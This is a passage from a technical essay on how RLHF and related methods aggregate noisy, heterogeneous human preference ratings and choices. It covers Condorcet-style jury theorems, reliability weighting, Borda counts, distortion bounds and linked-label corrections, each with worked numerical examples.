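It is doubtful that real crowds meet even the weaker condition. Pivato points out that people seek out others who already agree with them, which his network model leaves out, and that a few companies own most of the media. The most directly relevant result is from Dietrich and List (2004), *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*. In Condorcet's model, each juror's vote depends directly on whether the defendant is guilty, whereas in theirs, guilt affects the evidence and the evidence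 affects the votes. The jurors' votes are independent given the evidence, but the evidence can mislead even a perfectly competent juror.

For example, suppose the evidence is misleading in 10 percent of cases, and each juror reads it correctly 60 percent of the time. A majority of three jurors reaches the right verdict about 62 percent of the time, and a majority of 101 about 88 percent. As the jury grows, this probability approaches 90 percent. Dietrich and List prove that the limit is always the probability that the evidence is not misleading. They also show that if "beyond reasonable doubt" requires enough certainty, no jury, however large, can meet the standard for conviction.

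Pivato summarises their result as showing that a crowd drawing only on a small set of sources can't be more reliable than those sources. A simple model shows how this fits with his own theorem. Suppose there are k newspapers whose errors are independent with variance s². Each rater believes one newspaper, picked at random, and adds a private error. Two raters read the same newspaper with probability 1/k, so their errors have covariance s²/k. This covariance doesn't shrink as more raters join, so Pivato's condition fails. With five newspapers, the average of a million raters is about as accurate as the average of the five newspapers.

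The two theorems are compatible, and which one applies depends on whether the number of independent sources grows with the number of raters. A developer who hires another 10,000 people and gives them all the same instruction sheet adds private errors that can cancel out, but no new source. The part of a rating that reflects what the rater wants depends less on sources, since people can know that they dislike being patronised without having read it anywhere. Guesses about what an illness is like depend fully on them.

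### When some answers are harder to judge

Errors can differ in size between answers as well as between people. If the errors have a mean of zero, an average of ratings stays unbiased even when some answers are much harder to judge than others, but this isn't guaranteed with rankings.

Suppose the true values of answers A, B and C are 5.2, 5.0 and 5.1. Raters judge A and C to within about 0.1, but their estimates of B have a standard deviation of 3. About 47 percent of raters will put B first, because their estimates of B are often far too high, and only about 40 percent will put A first. If the developer counts first places, B wins even though it is the worst answer. In head-to-head votes, A beats both B and C.

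*Ranked Voting on Social Networks* (Procaccia, Shah and Sodomka, 2015) considers voters who form their estimates in conversations, so that acquaintances' votes depend on each other. It proves that if all the estimates are equally noisy, a wide range of voting rules recovers the true ranking in a large network, even if no one knows who talked to whom. If the noise varies, many rules based on positions in the ranking fail, but the rules that follow pairwise majorities still recover it.

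### Weighting raters by their reliability

Suppose two people estimate the weight of an ox without bias, one with an error variance of 1 and the other with a variance of 4. Using the better guess alone gives a variance of 1, while the plain average gives a worse variance of (1 + 4)/4 = 1.25. But weighting the better guess by 0.8 and the other by 0.2 gives 0.64 × 1 + 0.04 × 4 = 0.8, which is lower than both. In general, if errors are independent, the most precise weighted average weights each person's estimate in proportion to 1/σᵢ², where σᵢ² is that person's error variance.

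Pitis and Zhang (2020), in *Objective Social Choice*, derive such weights for voters who have each sampled the options a different number of times. A voter with four times as many samples has a quarter of the variance and gets four times the weight. If voters only choose between two options instead of giving numbers, the weight is proportional to 1/σᵢ, so the same voter gets twice the weight. But Pitis and Zhang say it is natural to count everyone equally when the goal is to reach a compromise rather than estimate a fact.

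Equal weights also mean different things in the two tasks. In *Voting rules as statistical estimators*, Pivato (2011) proved that a rule that adds up points from each voter treats voters alike if and only if it can be interpreted as a best guess at a correct answer, assuming all voters have the same pattern of errors. Weighting everyone's guesses about the ox equally therefore assumes that people are equally reliable, which may be false, whereas weighting their wants equally treats each person as mattering as much as the next.

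Here is what happens when a developer uses reliability weights on wants. The assistant is considering a switch from gentle to blunt answers. The switch would make 500 people better off by 1 point each and another 500 worse off by 1.2 points each. The second group are answering in a foreign language, so their reports have an error variance of 4, compared with 1 for the first group. All errors are independent and average zero. The true average effect is

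(500 × 1 − 500 × 1.2) / 1,000 = −0.1

so the assistant should stay gentle. With inverse-variance weights, each person in the second group counts a quarter as much as each person in the first, and the expected result is

(1 × 1 − 0.25 × 1.2) / 1.25 = +0.56

The weighted estimate favours the switch, with a standard error of 0.04, so it practically always gives the wrong answer. With equal weights, the estimate is unbiased and has a standard error of 0.05. If the errors in the average are roughly normal, it gets the sign wrong about 2 percent of the time. The weighting reduced the standard error by 0.01 and introduced a bias of 0.66. Any weight below about 0.83 for the second group would have reversed the decision.

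### A little weighting, or none

One could still argue for giving noisy raters less weight than steady ones, but more than the inverse-variance formula gives them. This accepts some bias to reduce variance, which can be worthwhile when there are few raters. The benefit depends on how much the two groups' wants differ. The table shows the weight for a noisy rater that minimises the mean squared error when a steady rater has a weight of 1, again with error variances of 1 and 4 and equal-sized groups.

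| Total number of raters | Groups' average wants are the same | Averages differ by 0.1 | Averages differ by 2.2, as in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.998 |

With ten raters and a difference of 0.1, the best weights cut the typical error of the average from 0.50 to 0.40. If the difference is 2.2 instead, they cut it only to 0.48. With 1,000 raters and the larger difference, the best weights are almost equal. Adding raters reduces the variance but not the bias from undercounting a group, so the case for equal weights gets stronger as the number of raters grows.

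The developer doesn't know in advance how far the groups differ. But with 500 people in each group, the developer can estimate the difference from the ratings with a standard error of 0.1, so a gap of 2.2 would be obvious. Before giving noisy and steady raters different weights, the developer should compare what they want on average. It may also be possible to weight people by reliability within each group while holding the group's total weight at its share of the population. This gains precision without favouring one group, but only if reliability is unrelated to what people want within each group.

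To do any of this, the developer must know whose reports are noisy. Asking someone the same question twice gives some evidence of that, but measuring how often they disagree with the majority does not, because it counts an unusual preference as an error.

Equal weights are hardest to justify for a rater who clicks at random. On a scale from 0 to 10, the clicks average 5 whatever the rater's utility is, so the errors don't average to zero, and the rater counts as someone who is indifferent between all the answers. Excluding this rater amounts to assuming that they want what everyone else wants. That is probably better than treating them as indifferent if the raters who click at random are a cross-section of the population, but it is a bad assumption if they are mostly people who couldn't read the text.

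### Discounting raters who agree

When everyone is estimating the same fact, weighting can help with correlated raters as it does with noisy ones. If a developer knew all the variances and covariances, the weights that gave the most precise estimate would give less to raters who duplicate each other. Suppose the raters fall into equally accurate groups, with errors that are identical within a group and independent between groups. Each group should then get the same total weight, so a member of a group of 20 gets a twentieth of the weight of a rater in a group of one.

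The developer usually doesn't know who belongs to which group. *Aggregating Correlated Estimations with (Almost) no Training* (Delemazure, Durand and Mathieu, 2023) proposes a rule called Embedded Voting that infers the groups from the scores. In the ideal case, where the groups are known, the rule adds up an answer's scores within each group and multiplies the totals. Adding a copy of each member of a group doubles the product for every answer, so the winner stays the same.

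When the groups are unknown, the rule represents each rater by their scores on all the answers, rescaled so that every rater's scores have the same mean and spread. Raters whose scores rise and fall together are nearly copies of each other. For each answer, the rule builds a table in which each row is one rater's rescaled scores multiplied by the square root of that rater's score for the answer. Singular value decomposition then finds the main independent directions in the table and how much of the total score lies along each. The rule uses these amounts in place of the group totals, multiplies the largest ones, and picks the answer with the highest product.

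Delemazure and colleagues tested Embedded Voting on simulated choices between 20 options, with 20 agents who made nearly identical errors and four who erred independently. They rated each choice from 0 for the worst option available to 100 for the best. Following a single agent earned an average rating of 85, and following the plain average of all 24 agents earned 88. This small gain fits the variance formula, by which the 24 agents are worth about 1.4 independent ones. Embedded Voting earned 95, the same as a rule given the exact structure of the errors. A simpler method, which estimated the covariances directly from the agents' scores, earned 80, less than a single agent, because there were too few options to estimate them well.

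Embedded Voting also needs many options. With two options and no earlier data, its score fell to 75, compared with 86 for the rule that was given the structure. With two options, Embedded Voting reduces to a majority vote, as relative utilitarianism does.

With more options, the danger is instead that the rule will treat shared wants as shared errors. The simulation assumes that each option has one true value for everybody, so any agreement between agents beyond that value must come from shared errors. But people who rate answers for themselves may agree because they want the same thing. Suppose that 900 people share one set of wants and 100 share another, that their scores are free of error, and that the rule has correctly found the two groups. The 900 give answer A an 8 and answer B a 4, and the 100 give A a 2 and B a 6. A has the higher average, 7.4 to 4.2. But the rule multiplies the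 two groups' totals, which gives the 100 as much say as the 900. B wins because its product is 3,600 × 600 = 2,160,000, while A's is 7,200 × 200 = 1,440,000.

If the 900 had all copied their scores from one unreliable website, the discount would have been reasonable. The scores would look the same whether or not they had copied. Delemazure and colleagues make a related point with two agents who both score one option at 10 and another at 15. The agents may be exactly right or may share an error, and no calculation on the scores can determine which. *JABER* (2026), a method for combining labels from people and language models, keeps both explanations open while it gathers more labels. When the ratings are of what people want, the agents may instead be two people with the same tastes. They should then count as two people, but if they only share an error, their reports are worth little more than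 one.

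## Proofs about choices instead of ratings

The proofs so far mostly assume that raters give numbers, but developers usually train reward models on choices between two answers. A single choice shows which answer someone prefers but not by how much. Over many choices, a rater's mistakes give a clue about how strong the preference is, because people make more mistakes when two answers are close in value. So the developer needs the information in raters' errors, which were only a hindrance when raters gave numbers.

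### Strong preferences and careless raters

In the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a rater picks x over y depends on β(u(x) − u(y)), so choices can reveal only the product of β and the utility difference. Suppose two raters each pick the gentle answer over the blunt one 90 percent of the time. One may prefer it by 2.2 points and choose fairly carefully, with β = 1, while the other may prefer it by 4.4 points and choose more erratically, with β = 0.5. The product is 2.2 for both, so no number of further choices would distinguish the two raters. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives the reverse case, in which halving β makes a rater who was right 90 percent of the time right only 75 percent of the time, just as halving the utility difference would.

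Economists have the same problem when they study people who choose badly for themselves. Manski and Sheshinski (2023) argue in *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* that choice data rarely let researchers separate what people want from how far their behaviour falls short of it. They also argue that economists who recommend policies to correct such behaviour often claim to know more than they can.

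A pooled reward model is one reward function fitted to everybody's choices as if a single person had made them. It uses the same β for everyone, usually 1, which can give the wrong result when some raters are noisier than others. In the earlier example, switching from gentle to blunt answers would make 500 people better off by 1 point and another 500 worse off by 1.2, and the second group are answering in a foreign language. If both groups had β = 1, about 48 percent of choices would favour the switch, and the pooled model would correctly reject it. If the foreign language lowers the second group's β to 0.5, the figure rises to 54 percent, and the pooled model recommends a switch that lowers average welfare. The noisy group gets less weight, much as it would under reliability weights, although nobody chose to weight it less.

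Pivato similarly criticizes election models in which the chance of voting for a candidate depends on utility differences. These models turn utility into probability in the same way for every voter, which implicitly assumes that utility can be compared between people.

### Noise as a unit of utility

Some economists defend this comparison. In 1881 Francis Edgeworth wrote that "Just perceivable increments of pleasure, of all pleasures for all persons, are equateable." A just noticeable difference is the smallest difference that a person detects reliably, which in psychology experiments usually means 75 percent of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, this is a utility difference of (ln 3)/β, or about 1.1/β. Measuring people's utilities in just noticeable differences therefore multiplies each person's utilities by their own β, apart from a constant shared by everyone.

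Ng (1975), in *Bentham or Bergson?*, derived Edgeworth's proposal from an assumption about majorities. As Ng restates it in a later article, if nobody prefers y to x and at least half of the people prefer x to y, then x is socially better. If a change gives Ann slightly more than one just noticeable difference and takes slightly less than one from Bob, Ann notices and Bob doesn't, so the change is an improvement. The same is true if they swap roles. One of Ann's just noticeable differences must therefore be worth one of Bob's.

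Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, object that this assumption allows society to take a cent from someone as long as they don't notice. They assume instead that society has its own threshold, and that it notices a change to only one person's goods exactly when that person does. Raising anyone's utility by one just noticeable difference then raises social value by exactly one of society's just noticeable differences, whatever everyone else has. Social value is therefore the sum of people's utilities in these units, at least for outcomes that are whole numbers of just noticeable differences apart. Ng replies that taking the unnoticed cent also raises this sum if somebody else noticeably gains from it.

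Ng also points out that Argenziano and Gilboa's assumption makes sense only if people care just about their own goods and no goods are shared. An assistant's default way of giving bad news is shared, so it can't change for one person and stay the same for the rest. Ng suggests holding other people's utilities fixed instead of their goods, but accepts that data on consumers' choices are then not enough.

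The proposal gives sensible answers in many cases. Argenziano and Gilboa's examples include a disabled driver, who notices every extra 100 metres between the parking space and the door, and a poor person, for whom 100 dollars makes more noticeable differences than it does for a rich one. But they also discuss dividing an excellent and an ordinary bottle of wine between a connoisseur and someone who can hardly taste the difference. Counting noticeable differences gives the better bottle to the connoisseur, who may have been able to train their palate because they were rich. Argenziano and Gilboa answer that the other person could learn too, and that a longer calculation would include their later pleasure from good wine, but this helps only people who can learn. Edgeworth himself drew strongly unequal conclusions from differences in people's capacity for pleasure, and *Edgeworth's exact and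 naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism* (2025) connects those conclusions to a hierarchical view of evolution.

The objection is stronger for preference data than in the wine example, where the connoisseur at least enjoys the difference more. A rater who chooses erratically because they are tired or reading in a second language may care as much as anyone about how a doctor gives them news. Noise is a reasonable unit only to the extent that it comes from how much people care, and we can't tell its source from choices alone.

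### Why pooling is not averaging

Even if we accept Edgeworth's unit, a pooled model doesn't add up utilities in it. Suppose everyone has β = 1, and compared with the blunt answer, the gentle one is better by 2 points for 60 percent of people and worse by 4 points for the other 40 percent. The average difference is

0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4

so the blunt answer is better on average. But the people who gain pick the gentle answer 88.1 percent of the time, and the people who lose pick it 1.8 percent of the time. The overall rate is

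0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.018 ≈ 0.536

and the fitted reward difference is ln(0.536/0.464), or about +0.14. The pooled model prefers the gentle answer.

This happens because choice probabilities level off. A gain of 2 points raises the probability 38 percentage points above one half, but a loss of 4 points lowers it only 48 percentage points below. If the 40 percent stood to lose 4,000 points instead of 4, the rate would be 52.8 percent and the fitted reward would still be positive.

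Oddly, noisier raters would have given the right answer. In the table, everyone's utilities stay the same and only β changes. The last column divides the fitted reward by β so it can be compared with the true average of −0.4.

| β | Share of choices for the gentle answer | Fitted reward ÷ β |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 49.0% | −0.38 |
| 0.5 | 48.6% | −0.11 |
| 1 | 53.6% | +0.14 |
| 2 | 58.9% | +0.18 |

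When raters are very noisy, their choice probabilities stay in the middle of the curve, which is almost straight there, so large and small differences count in nearly the right proportion. As raters become less noisy, the result approaches a plain majority vote, which the gentle answer wins by 60 to 40. In this example the winner changes at β ≈ 0.66. However, noisier raters have to make more choices before the result is clear. With β = 0.1, the gentle answer's share is only one percentage point below half, and it takes about 11,000 choices before that gap is twice its standard error.

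Averaging people's choice probabilities has a principled justification when society also chooses at random. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024), in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, require that if every person would choose one option more often than another, society does too, and they extend this to other statements about probabilities on which everyone agrees. They prove that society's probabilities must then be a weighted average of individuals' probabilities. This result doesn't require comparing how strongly different people feel. In the example, equal weights would make society choose the gentle answer 53.6 percent of the time. RLHF instead turns the 53.6 percent into a higher score for that answer and then pushes the model towards it, which the theorem doesn't justify.

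### The pooled model counts wins

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a pooled model ranks answers by their Borda count, or average win rate.

The proof looks at the point where fitting stops because no small change to the scores would improve the fit. Let r(a) be answer a's fitted score, σ the logistic function, and p(a, c) the share of choices between a and c that go to a. At that point, for every answer a,

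Σ σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ p(a, c)

where both sums run over all the other answers c. The left side is the number of wins that the model predicts for a, and the right side is the number it actually gets, if each opponent counts once.

Suppose A has more actual wins than B but A's score is no higher. The model then predicts that A does no better than B against any third answer and wins at most half of its contests with B, so A's predicted wins can't exceed B's. But the predicted totals equal the actual ones, which contradicts A having more actual wins. The argument assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a model flexible enough to give each answer any score.

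If raters always pick the better answer by their own ranking, an answer's Borda count is its average percentile across their rankings, where the percentile is the share of other answers it beats. The count uses only how many alternatives an answer outranks, not how much it is worth to each person, so someone who would be devastated by their last choice counts the same as someone who would be slightly annoyed.

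Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. A few users need the grant badly. Mentioning it leads to higher average welfare, but the pooled model learns to leave it out.

They also tested the theorem on an artificial problem in which the options are numbers from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, everyone's utility is the number itself. From 0.8 upwards, half of the people get twice the number and the other half get zero, so the average is still the number. Their fitted scores closely followed the Borda count, which ranks option 1, the option with the highest average utility, level with option 0.45.

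Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the pooled ranking matches the ranking by average welfare if people's deviations from the average are independent between answers and have the same distribution for each answer (with a mild extra condition on that distribution). This covers cases in which every answer divides people to the same degree. The 60–40 example doesn't meet these conditions, because they would make the differences between two answers scatter symmetrically around their mean, and here the differences are +2.4 for 60 percent of people and −3.6 for the rest. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that every method that works from separate comparisons, even an unlimited number of them, gets the average ranking wrong for at least one population.

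They suggest fitting a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. On a dataset that mixed judgements of helpfulness with judgements of harmlessness, the answers explained 53 percent of the variation in the fitted utilities, compared with 89 and 77 percent when each kind of judgement had its own model. A developer can take a low percentage as a sign that something is missing. But the method doesn't distinguish a rater's random mistakes from differences between raters, so a developer can't tell from a wide range whether people want different things or are choosing carelessly.

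### When rankings are enough

Pivato's 2013 paper seems to contradict all this. It proves that, with three options and a large population, the Borda count very probably picks an option whose average welfare is close to the highest available. In this proof, the developer sees only the voters' true rankings, without any mistakes that could reveal how strongly they feel.

Pivato takes each person's ranking as given and fills in the utilities at random. For three options, he draws three numbers from some distribution and gives the largest to the person's first choice, the next to the second and the smallest to the last. A given place then has the same average utility for every person. In a large population, an option's average welfare depends almost entirely on how often it comes first, second and third, so the developer can find the best option by awarding each place points equal to its average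 utility. If the distribution is symmetric, second place's average utility is exactly halfway between those of first and last, so the points are equally spaced, as in the Borda count.

The 60–40 example shows what this assumes once the callous third answer, which everyone ranks last, is added back. The 600 rank the gentle answer first and the blunt one second, and the 400 do the opposite. With 2, 1 and 0 points for first, second and third place, gentle gets 1,600 points and blunt gets 1,400. On Pivato's assumptions gentle really is better, because the step from second place to first is worth as much on average to the 600 as to the 400. But in the example that step is worth 2 to the 600 and 4 to the 400, so blunt is better. Pivato explicitly rules out cases like this, in which people with one ranking have systematically stronger preferences than people with another. The example is consistent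 with the theorem because it breaks one of the theorem's assumptions, which is about what people want rather than about their errors.

With more than three options, the best number of points for each place also depends on the distribution. For seven options and a normal distribution, on a scale from −1 to 1, the top four places should get 1, 0.56, 0.26 and 0 points. The Borda count gives them 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, so it slightly overrates second and third place. Pivato says that only data can settle which distribution is right, but rankings alone don't contain that information.

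Pivato also shows that a majority picks whichever of two options has the higher average utility if the mean and the median of people's utility differences have the same sign. This condition fails in the 60–40 example, where the median is +2 and the mean is −0.4. The signs must agree when the mean is further from zero than the standard deviation, which is about 2.9 in that example. In a large population, they also almost certainly agree if people's utilities follow a joint normal distribution in which no two options have the same mean. Majorities are therefore most reliable when one option is much better on average or when opinion is spread evenly around its centre, and least reliable when a minority has much more at stake.

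Approval voting, in which people tick every option they find good enough, works under a similar assumption. The average value of a ticked option must not depend on who ticked it, and the same goes for unticked ones.

### How much a developer can lose

If strength of preference may depend on what people prefer, a method that uses only choices will sometimes pick the wrong answer. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) worked out how much welfare this can lose. They measure the loss by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average welfare to the average welfare a method achieves. They assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone has the same β. They also assume an unlimited number of raters, so the loss doesn't come from having too little data.

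If each rater makes only one choice and there are many options, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

With β = 5, a rater picks the best possible answer over the worst possible one 99.3 percent of the time. The formula gives 2.5 × 1.0067/0.9933, or about 2.53. This means that in the worst population, the best method achieves only about 39 percent of the possible average welfare.

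The reason is again that the curve levels off. At β = 5, a very small preference moves a rater's choice probability by 1.25 per unit of utility, while a full-strength preference of 1 unit moves it by only 0.493. Very weak preferences therefore count 1.25/0.493 ≈ 2.53 times as much per unit as the strongest.

The proof builds a population that exploits this. About 20 percent of people assign a utility of 1 to one special answer and 0 to the rest. The other 80 percent assign 0 to the special answer and 0.1 to the rest. The special answer's average welfare is about 0.20, and every other answer's is about 0.08. Yet if the proportions are set exactly right, choices between any two answers split 50–50, so the developer can't tell which answer is special. Picking one of the others reduces average welfare by a factor of about 2.5. This factor approaches 2.53 as the majority's preference gets weaker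 and the proportions are adjusted to keep the split even.

If each rater makes several choices, a method could in principle use the links between them. The lower bound then applies only to methods, such as RLHF, that rarely or never choose an answer that loses every head-to-head vote. Shirali and colleagues have studied linked labels, which are based on this idea of using the links between a rater's choices.

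Nash learning from human feedback matches the lower bound exactly. It looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix beats in more than half of head-to-head choices, rather than scoring answers. That includes the permitted mix with the highest average welfare. When β = 5, head-to-head choices underweight large preferences by a factor of at most 2.53, so the highest average welfare is at most 2.53 times that of the mix Nash learning finds. This guarantee holds whichever answers the developer compares and however closely the model must stay to its original behaviour.

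RLHF has weaker guarantees. If the model is free to move to any answer, it ends up at the Borda winner. Gölz and colleagues proved that the Borda winner loses at most the square of the unavoidable factor (this square is about 6.4 when β = 5), and that for large β it can lose a factor of about β.

The loss can be far greater when a penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour. In an example of their construction with β = 5, the model gives answers A and B equally often before training and almost never gives C, but almost every comparison that includes A or B pairs it with C.

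| | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97 percent of people | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 percent of people | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average welfare | 0.194 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

C easily beats both A and B, but B wins 3.6 percent of its contests with C, mostly because of the 3 percent, while A wins only 3.2 percent, so B gets a higher score than A. The penalty prevents the model from moving to C, so it moves to B and achieves an average welfare of 0.03 instead of a possible 0.194, which is more than 6 times higher. With β = 10, a similar example loses a factor of more than 600. In general, the loss can grow exponentially with β, and Gölz and colleagues show that it has no limit if the developer may choose which answers to pair with each other.

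### The reply, and the results on rankings

The example depends on the model almost never giving the answer that dominates the comparisons. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026), a reply to the original paper, shows that this mismatch causes the exponential loss. Nika Haghtalab is an author of both papers. The reply analyses a version of RLHF that limits how extreme the rewards can be. In a representative case, the distortion grows roughly in proportion to β × B, where B is a bound on the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's frequency in the comparisons and its frequency in the original model's output.

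Because of the logarithm, B grows slowly with that ratio. It is about 7 if the ratio is at most 1,000, and about 14 if the ratio is at most a million. With no mismatch, the distortion is proportional to β, which is the best any method can do apart from a constant factor. The lay summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* describes the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. A developer can avoid the mismatch by drawing the answers for comparison from the model that is about to be trained, rather than reusing old comparisons from a different model.

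This is a reply to the exponential result only. The unavoidable factor remains, and with β = 5 it is still 2.53.

In *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, Alipour and Goyal (2026) study raters who submit whole rankings with random errors. Each rater picks a first choice with probability proportional to e^(βu), then picks a second from the remaining options in the same way, and so on. The probability that a rater ranks one option above another then follows the Bradley–Terry model. They prove that the Borda count loses at most twice the unavoidable factor. With β = 5, this bound is about 5.1, an improvement on the earlier 6.4. The same bound holds for Copeland's rule, which picks the option that wins the most head-to-head majorities, and it does not depend on the number of options.

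Rules that use only first choices do much worse. Counting first places can lose a factor of about 73 when β = 5 and there are 150 or more options, because similar options split the vote. Picking one rater at random and following their first choice can lose a factor close to the number of options.

When voters never make mistakes, the theory ranks these rules in almost the opposite order. Counting first places is then the best rule that doesn't use chance (if everyone's utilities add up to 1), and the losses of the Borda count and Copeland's rule have no limit. Random errors help these two rules because they make the rankings reflect how strongly voters prefer one option to another. If 51 people slightly prefer x and 49 strongly prefer y, error-free rankings show only 51 against 49, but with errors the 51 will often put y first.

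However, all these guarantees allow people to feel differently about the answers but assume that everyone has the same β, which controls how noisy their choices are. Suppose that half of the raters would gain 1 unit from A but choose at random, while the other half have β = 5 and would gain 0.01 from B. B gets 50.6 percent of the choices, although A's average welfare is 0.5 and B's is 0.005. If the second group's preference is weaker, B still wins, and the ratio of A's welfare to B's can grow without limit.

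### Reports that rise in a straight line

Gölz and colleagues explain what kind of report would avoid the otherwise unavoidable loss. They refer to a 2011 model by Caragiannis and Procaccia in which each person's utilities add up to 1, and each person votes for a single option with a probability equal to its utility to them. The expected number of votes for an option then equals its total utility, so with enough voters, the option with the most votes is the best one.

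Votes aren't essential to this. Suppose that the probability of some report is a + b × u, with the same a and b for everyone. Averaging over people gives

average probability = a + b × average welfare

If b is positive, the option with the highest rate of such reports also has the highest average welfare, no matter how people's preferences are distributed. No curved relationship guarantees this, because the rate of reports would then depend on the spread of people's welfare as well as its average.

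In the 60–40 example, suppose raters picked the gentle answer with probability 1/2 + d/10, where d is the rater's utility difference. The 60 percent would pick it 70 percent of the time, and the 40 percent would pick it 10 percent of the time. The overall rate would be 46 percent, which is 1/2 − 0.4/10, so the blunt answer would correctly win.

People's choices between two answers don't follow such a line in the Bradley–Terry model, but a developer can, for example, draw a whole number from 1 to 10 at random and ask whether the rater would give an answer at least that many points. Someone who thinks it deserves a 7 says yes to seven of the ten possible numbers, so the chance of a yes is 0.7. In the original example with 1,000 raters, the blunt answer would get about 72 percent yeses and the gentle one about 58 percent, which matches their average ratings of 7.2 and 5.8. These estimates are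 less precise than those from full ratings. If the 1,000 raters are a random sample from a large population, the standard error for the blunt answer is about 0.14 points, compared with 0.05 for full ratings.

Ordinary ratings work for the same reason. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if raters report their utilities as numbers and the developer fits a model by least squares, the fitted scores converge to average welfare, even though the model isn't given the raters' identities. Halpern and colleagues list ratings, critiques and written comments among the kinds of feedback developers can use.

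A straight line removes the loss from the curve, but the slope b still has to be the same for everyone. Someone who stretches the rating scale has a steeper slope, so b is again the unknown scale factor. Caragiannis and Procaccia fix the units by making everyone's utilities add up to 1. This is a convention for comparing people, like the 0-to-1 scale in relative utilitarianism.

Answering at random also lowers the slope. If every rater says yes or no at random a tenth of the time, the chance of a yes becomes 0.05 + 0.09u. The line is still straight, so the ranking of the answers doesn't change. If only the raters who read in a foreign language do this, their slope is a tenth lower than everyone else's, and the average gives too little weight to what they want.

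## Simulations that test whether the average can be recovered

Researchers can't observe real raters' utilities, so they can't check an estimate of average welfare against the truth. In a simulation, they set the utilities themselves, generate noisy choices from them, and measure how far a method's result is from the known average. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) tests several methods of learning from people with different preferences this way, and proves some limits on what any such method can do.

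### Two populations, one dataset

In the 60–40 example, the gentle answer gets 53.6 percent of the choices, although the blunt answer is better on average. The gentle answer would get the same share if everyone preferred it by 0.14 points. If each rater is anonymous and makes only one choice, the two cases produce datasets that look alike at any size, even though the best policy differs between them.

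As Siththaranjan and colleagues found, no method can always learn the average ranking from such choices. Shirali and colleagues extend this result to every model in which choice probabilities change without jumps as utility differences change. One of their proofs starts with any population and multiplies everyone's utilities by, say, 1,000. It then adds indifferent people until the original ones make up only a thousandth of the total. The average utilities are the same as before, but 999 in 1,000 choices are now coin flips. With a larger multiplier, the data become as uninformative as you like, whatever the true ranking is. (The argument needs utilities without an upper limit, so it doesn't contradict the earlier result about reports that rise in a straight line.)

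### Two choices from the same person

A developer can do better with linked labels, which are choices known to come from the same person, even if that person is anonymous. Shirali and colleagues use them to correct direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model.

Let d be a rater's utility difference between two answers, d̄ its average over all raters, and σ the logistic function, with β = 1. Ordinary DPO in effect assumes that the share of choices for the first answer is σ(d̄), which is right only if everybody has the same d. Expanding σ around d̄ gives a better approximation:

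share of choices ≈ σ(d̄) + ½ × σ″(d̄) × (variance of d)

The term with the slope of the curve drops out because people's deviations from the mean average to zero. The rest depends on σ″, which measures how the curve bends, and on how much people differ.

Estimating that variance requires knowing which choices came from the same person. Suppose each person chooses between the same two answers twice, with independent errors, and let p be a person's probability of picking the first answer. The share of people who pick it both times is the average of p². Subtracting the square of the average p leaves the variance of p, and dividing by the squared slope of the curve at d̄ gives the approximate variance of d. To avoid asking anyone the same question twice, Shirali and colleagues train a second model on pairs of different questions to predict how often one person would pick the first answer in both,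 and then apply it to a question paired with itself.

In the 60–40 example, 46.6 percent of people would pick the gentle answer twice. The variance of p is therefore 0.466 − 0.536², or about 0.179, which gives an estimated variance of d of about 3.1. This is below the true variance of 8.6 because choice probabilities level off. At the true average of −0.4, the uncorrected formula predicts that the gentle answer gets 40.1 percent of choices, and the corrected formula predicts 47.5 percent. The actual share is 53.6 percent, so the correction removes a little over half of the error.

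Algebra shows that, for a single pair of answers, the correction can't change the winner unless it uses a variance above 4. With several answers, it can change the ranking even at lower variances. Suppose A and B each win 70 percent of their contests with C, but people disagree about A with a variance of 2 and agree completely about B. The pooled model places both 0.85 points above C. The correction moves A to about 1.4 points above C, ahead of B, because an answer people disagree about needs a larger average lead to win 70 percent of their choices.

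Two choices per person are not enough for an exact answer. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, point out that k choices from each person reveal only the averages of p, p² and so on up to pᵏ, and two populations can match on all of these yet have opposite rankings. They prove that the number of choices each person must be available for grows with the logarithm of 1/gap, where the gap is the smallest difference in average utility that matters. Halving the gap therefore adds only a fixed number of choices. The obvious method estimates each person's utility difference separately and averages the results. It caps estimates at the largest possible value, which biases them, and halving the gap can quadruple the number of choices it needs.

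Their most economical method uses the identity

ln(p/(1 − p)) = Σ [pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ]/k

where the sum runs over k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Since pᵏ is the probability of picking the first answer k times in a row, unbroken runs of choices are all the method needs. It draws a random number of repetitions for each person, usually a small one, and gives extra weight to the rare long runs. In simulations with five options and utilities between 0 and 1, Aiyer and Shao reduced the gap from 0.06 to 0.002, and the method never used more than 2.24 choices per person on average. It assumes that everyone has the same known β and that people decide afresh each time instead of remembering what they said.

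### Counting only unanimous panels

Suppose raters fall into equally common types, raters of the same type have the same utilities, and the developer knows each rater's type. For every pair of answers, a panel with one rater of each type makes a choice. Shirali and colleagues found a training loss that recovers average utility exactly from these choices if they follow the Bradley–Terry model.

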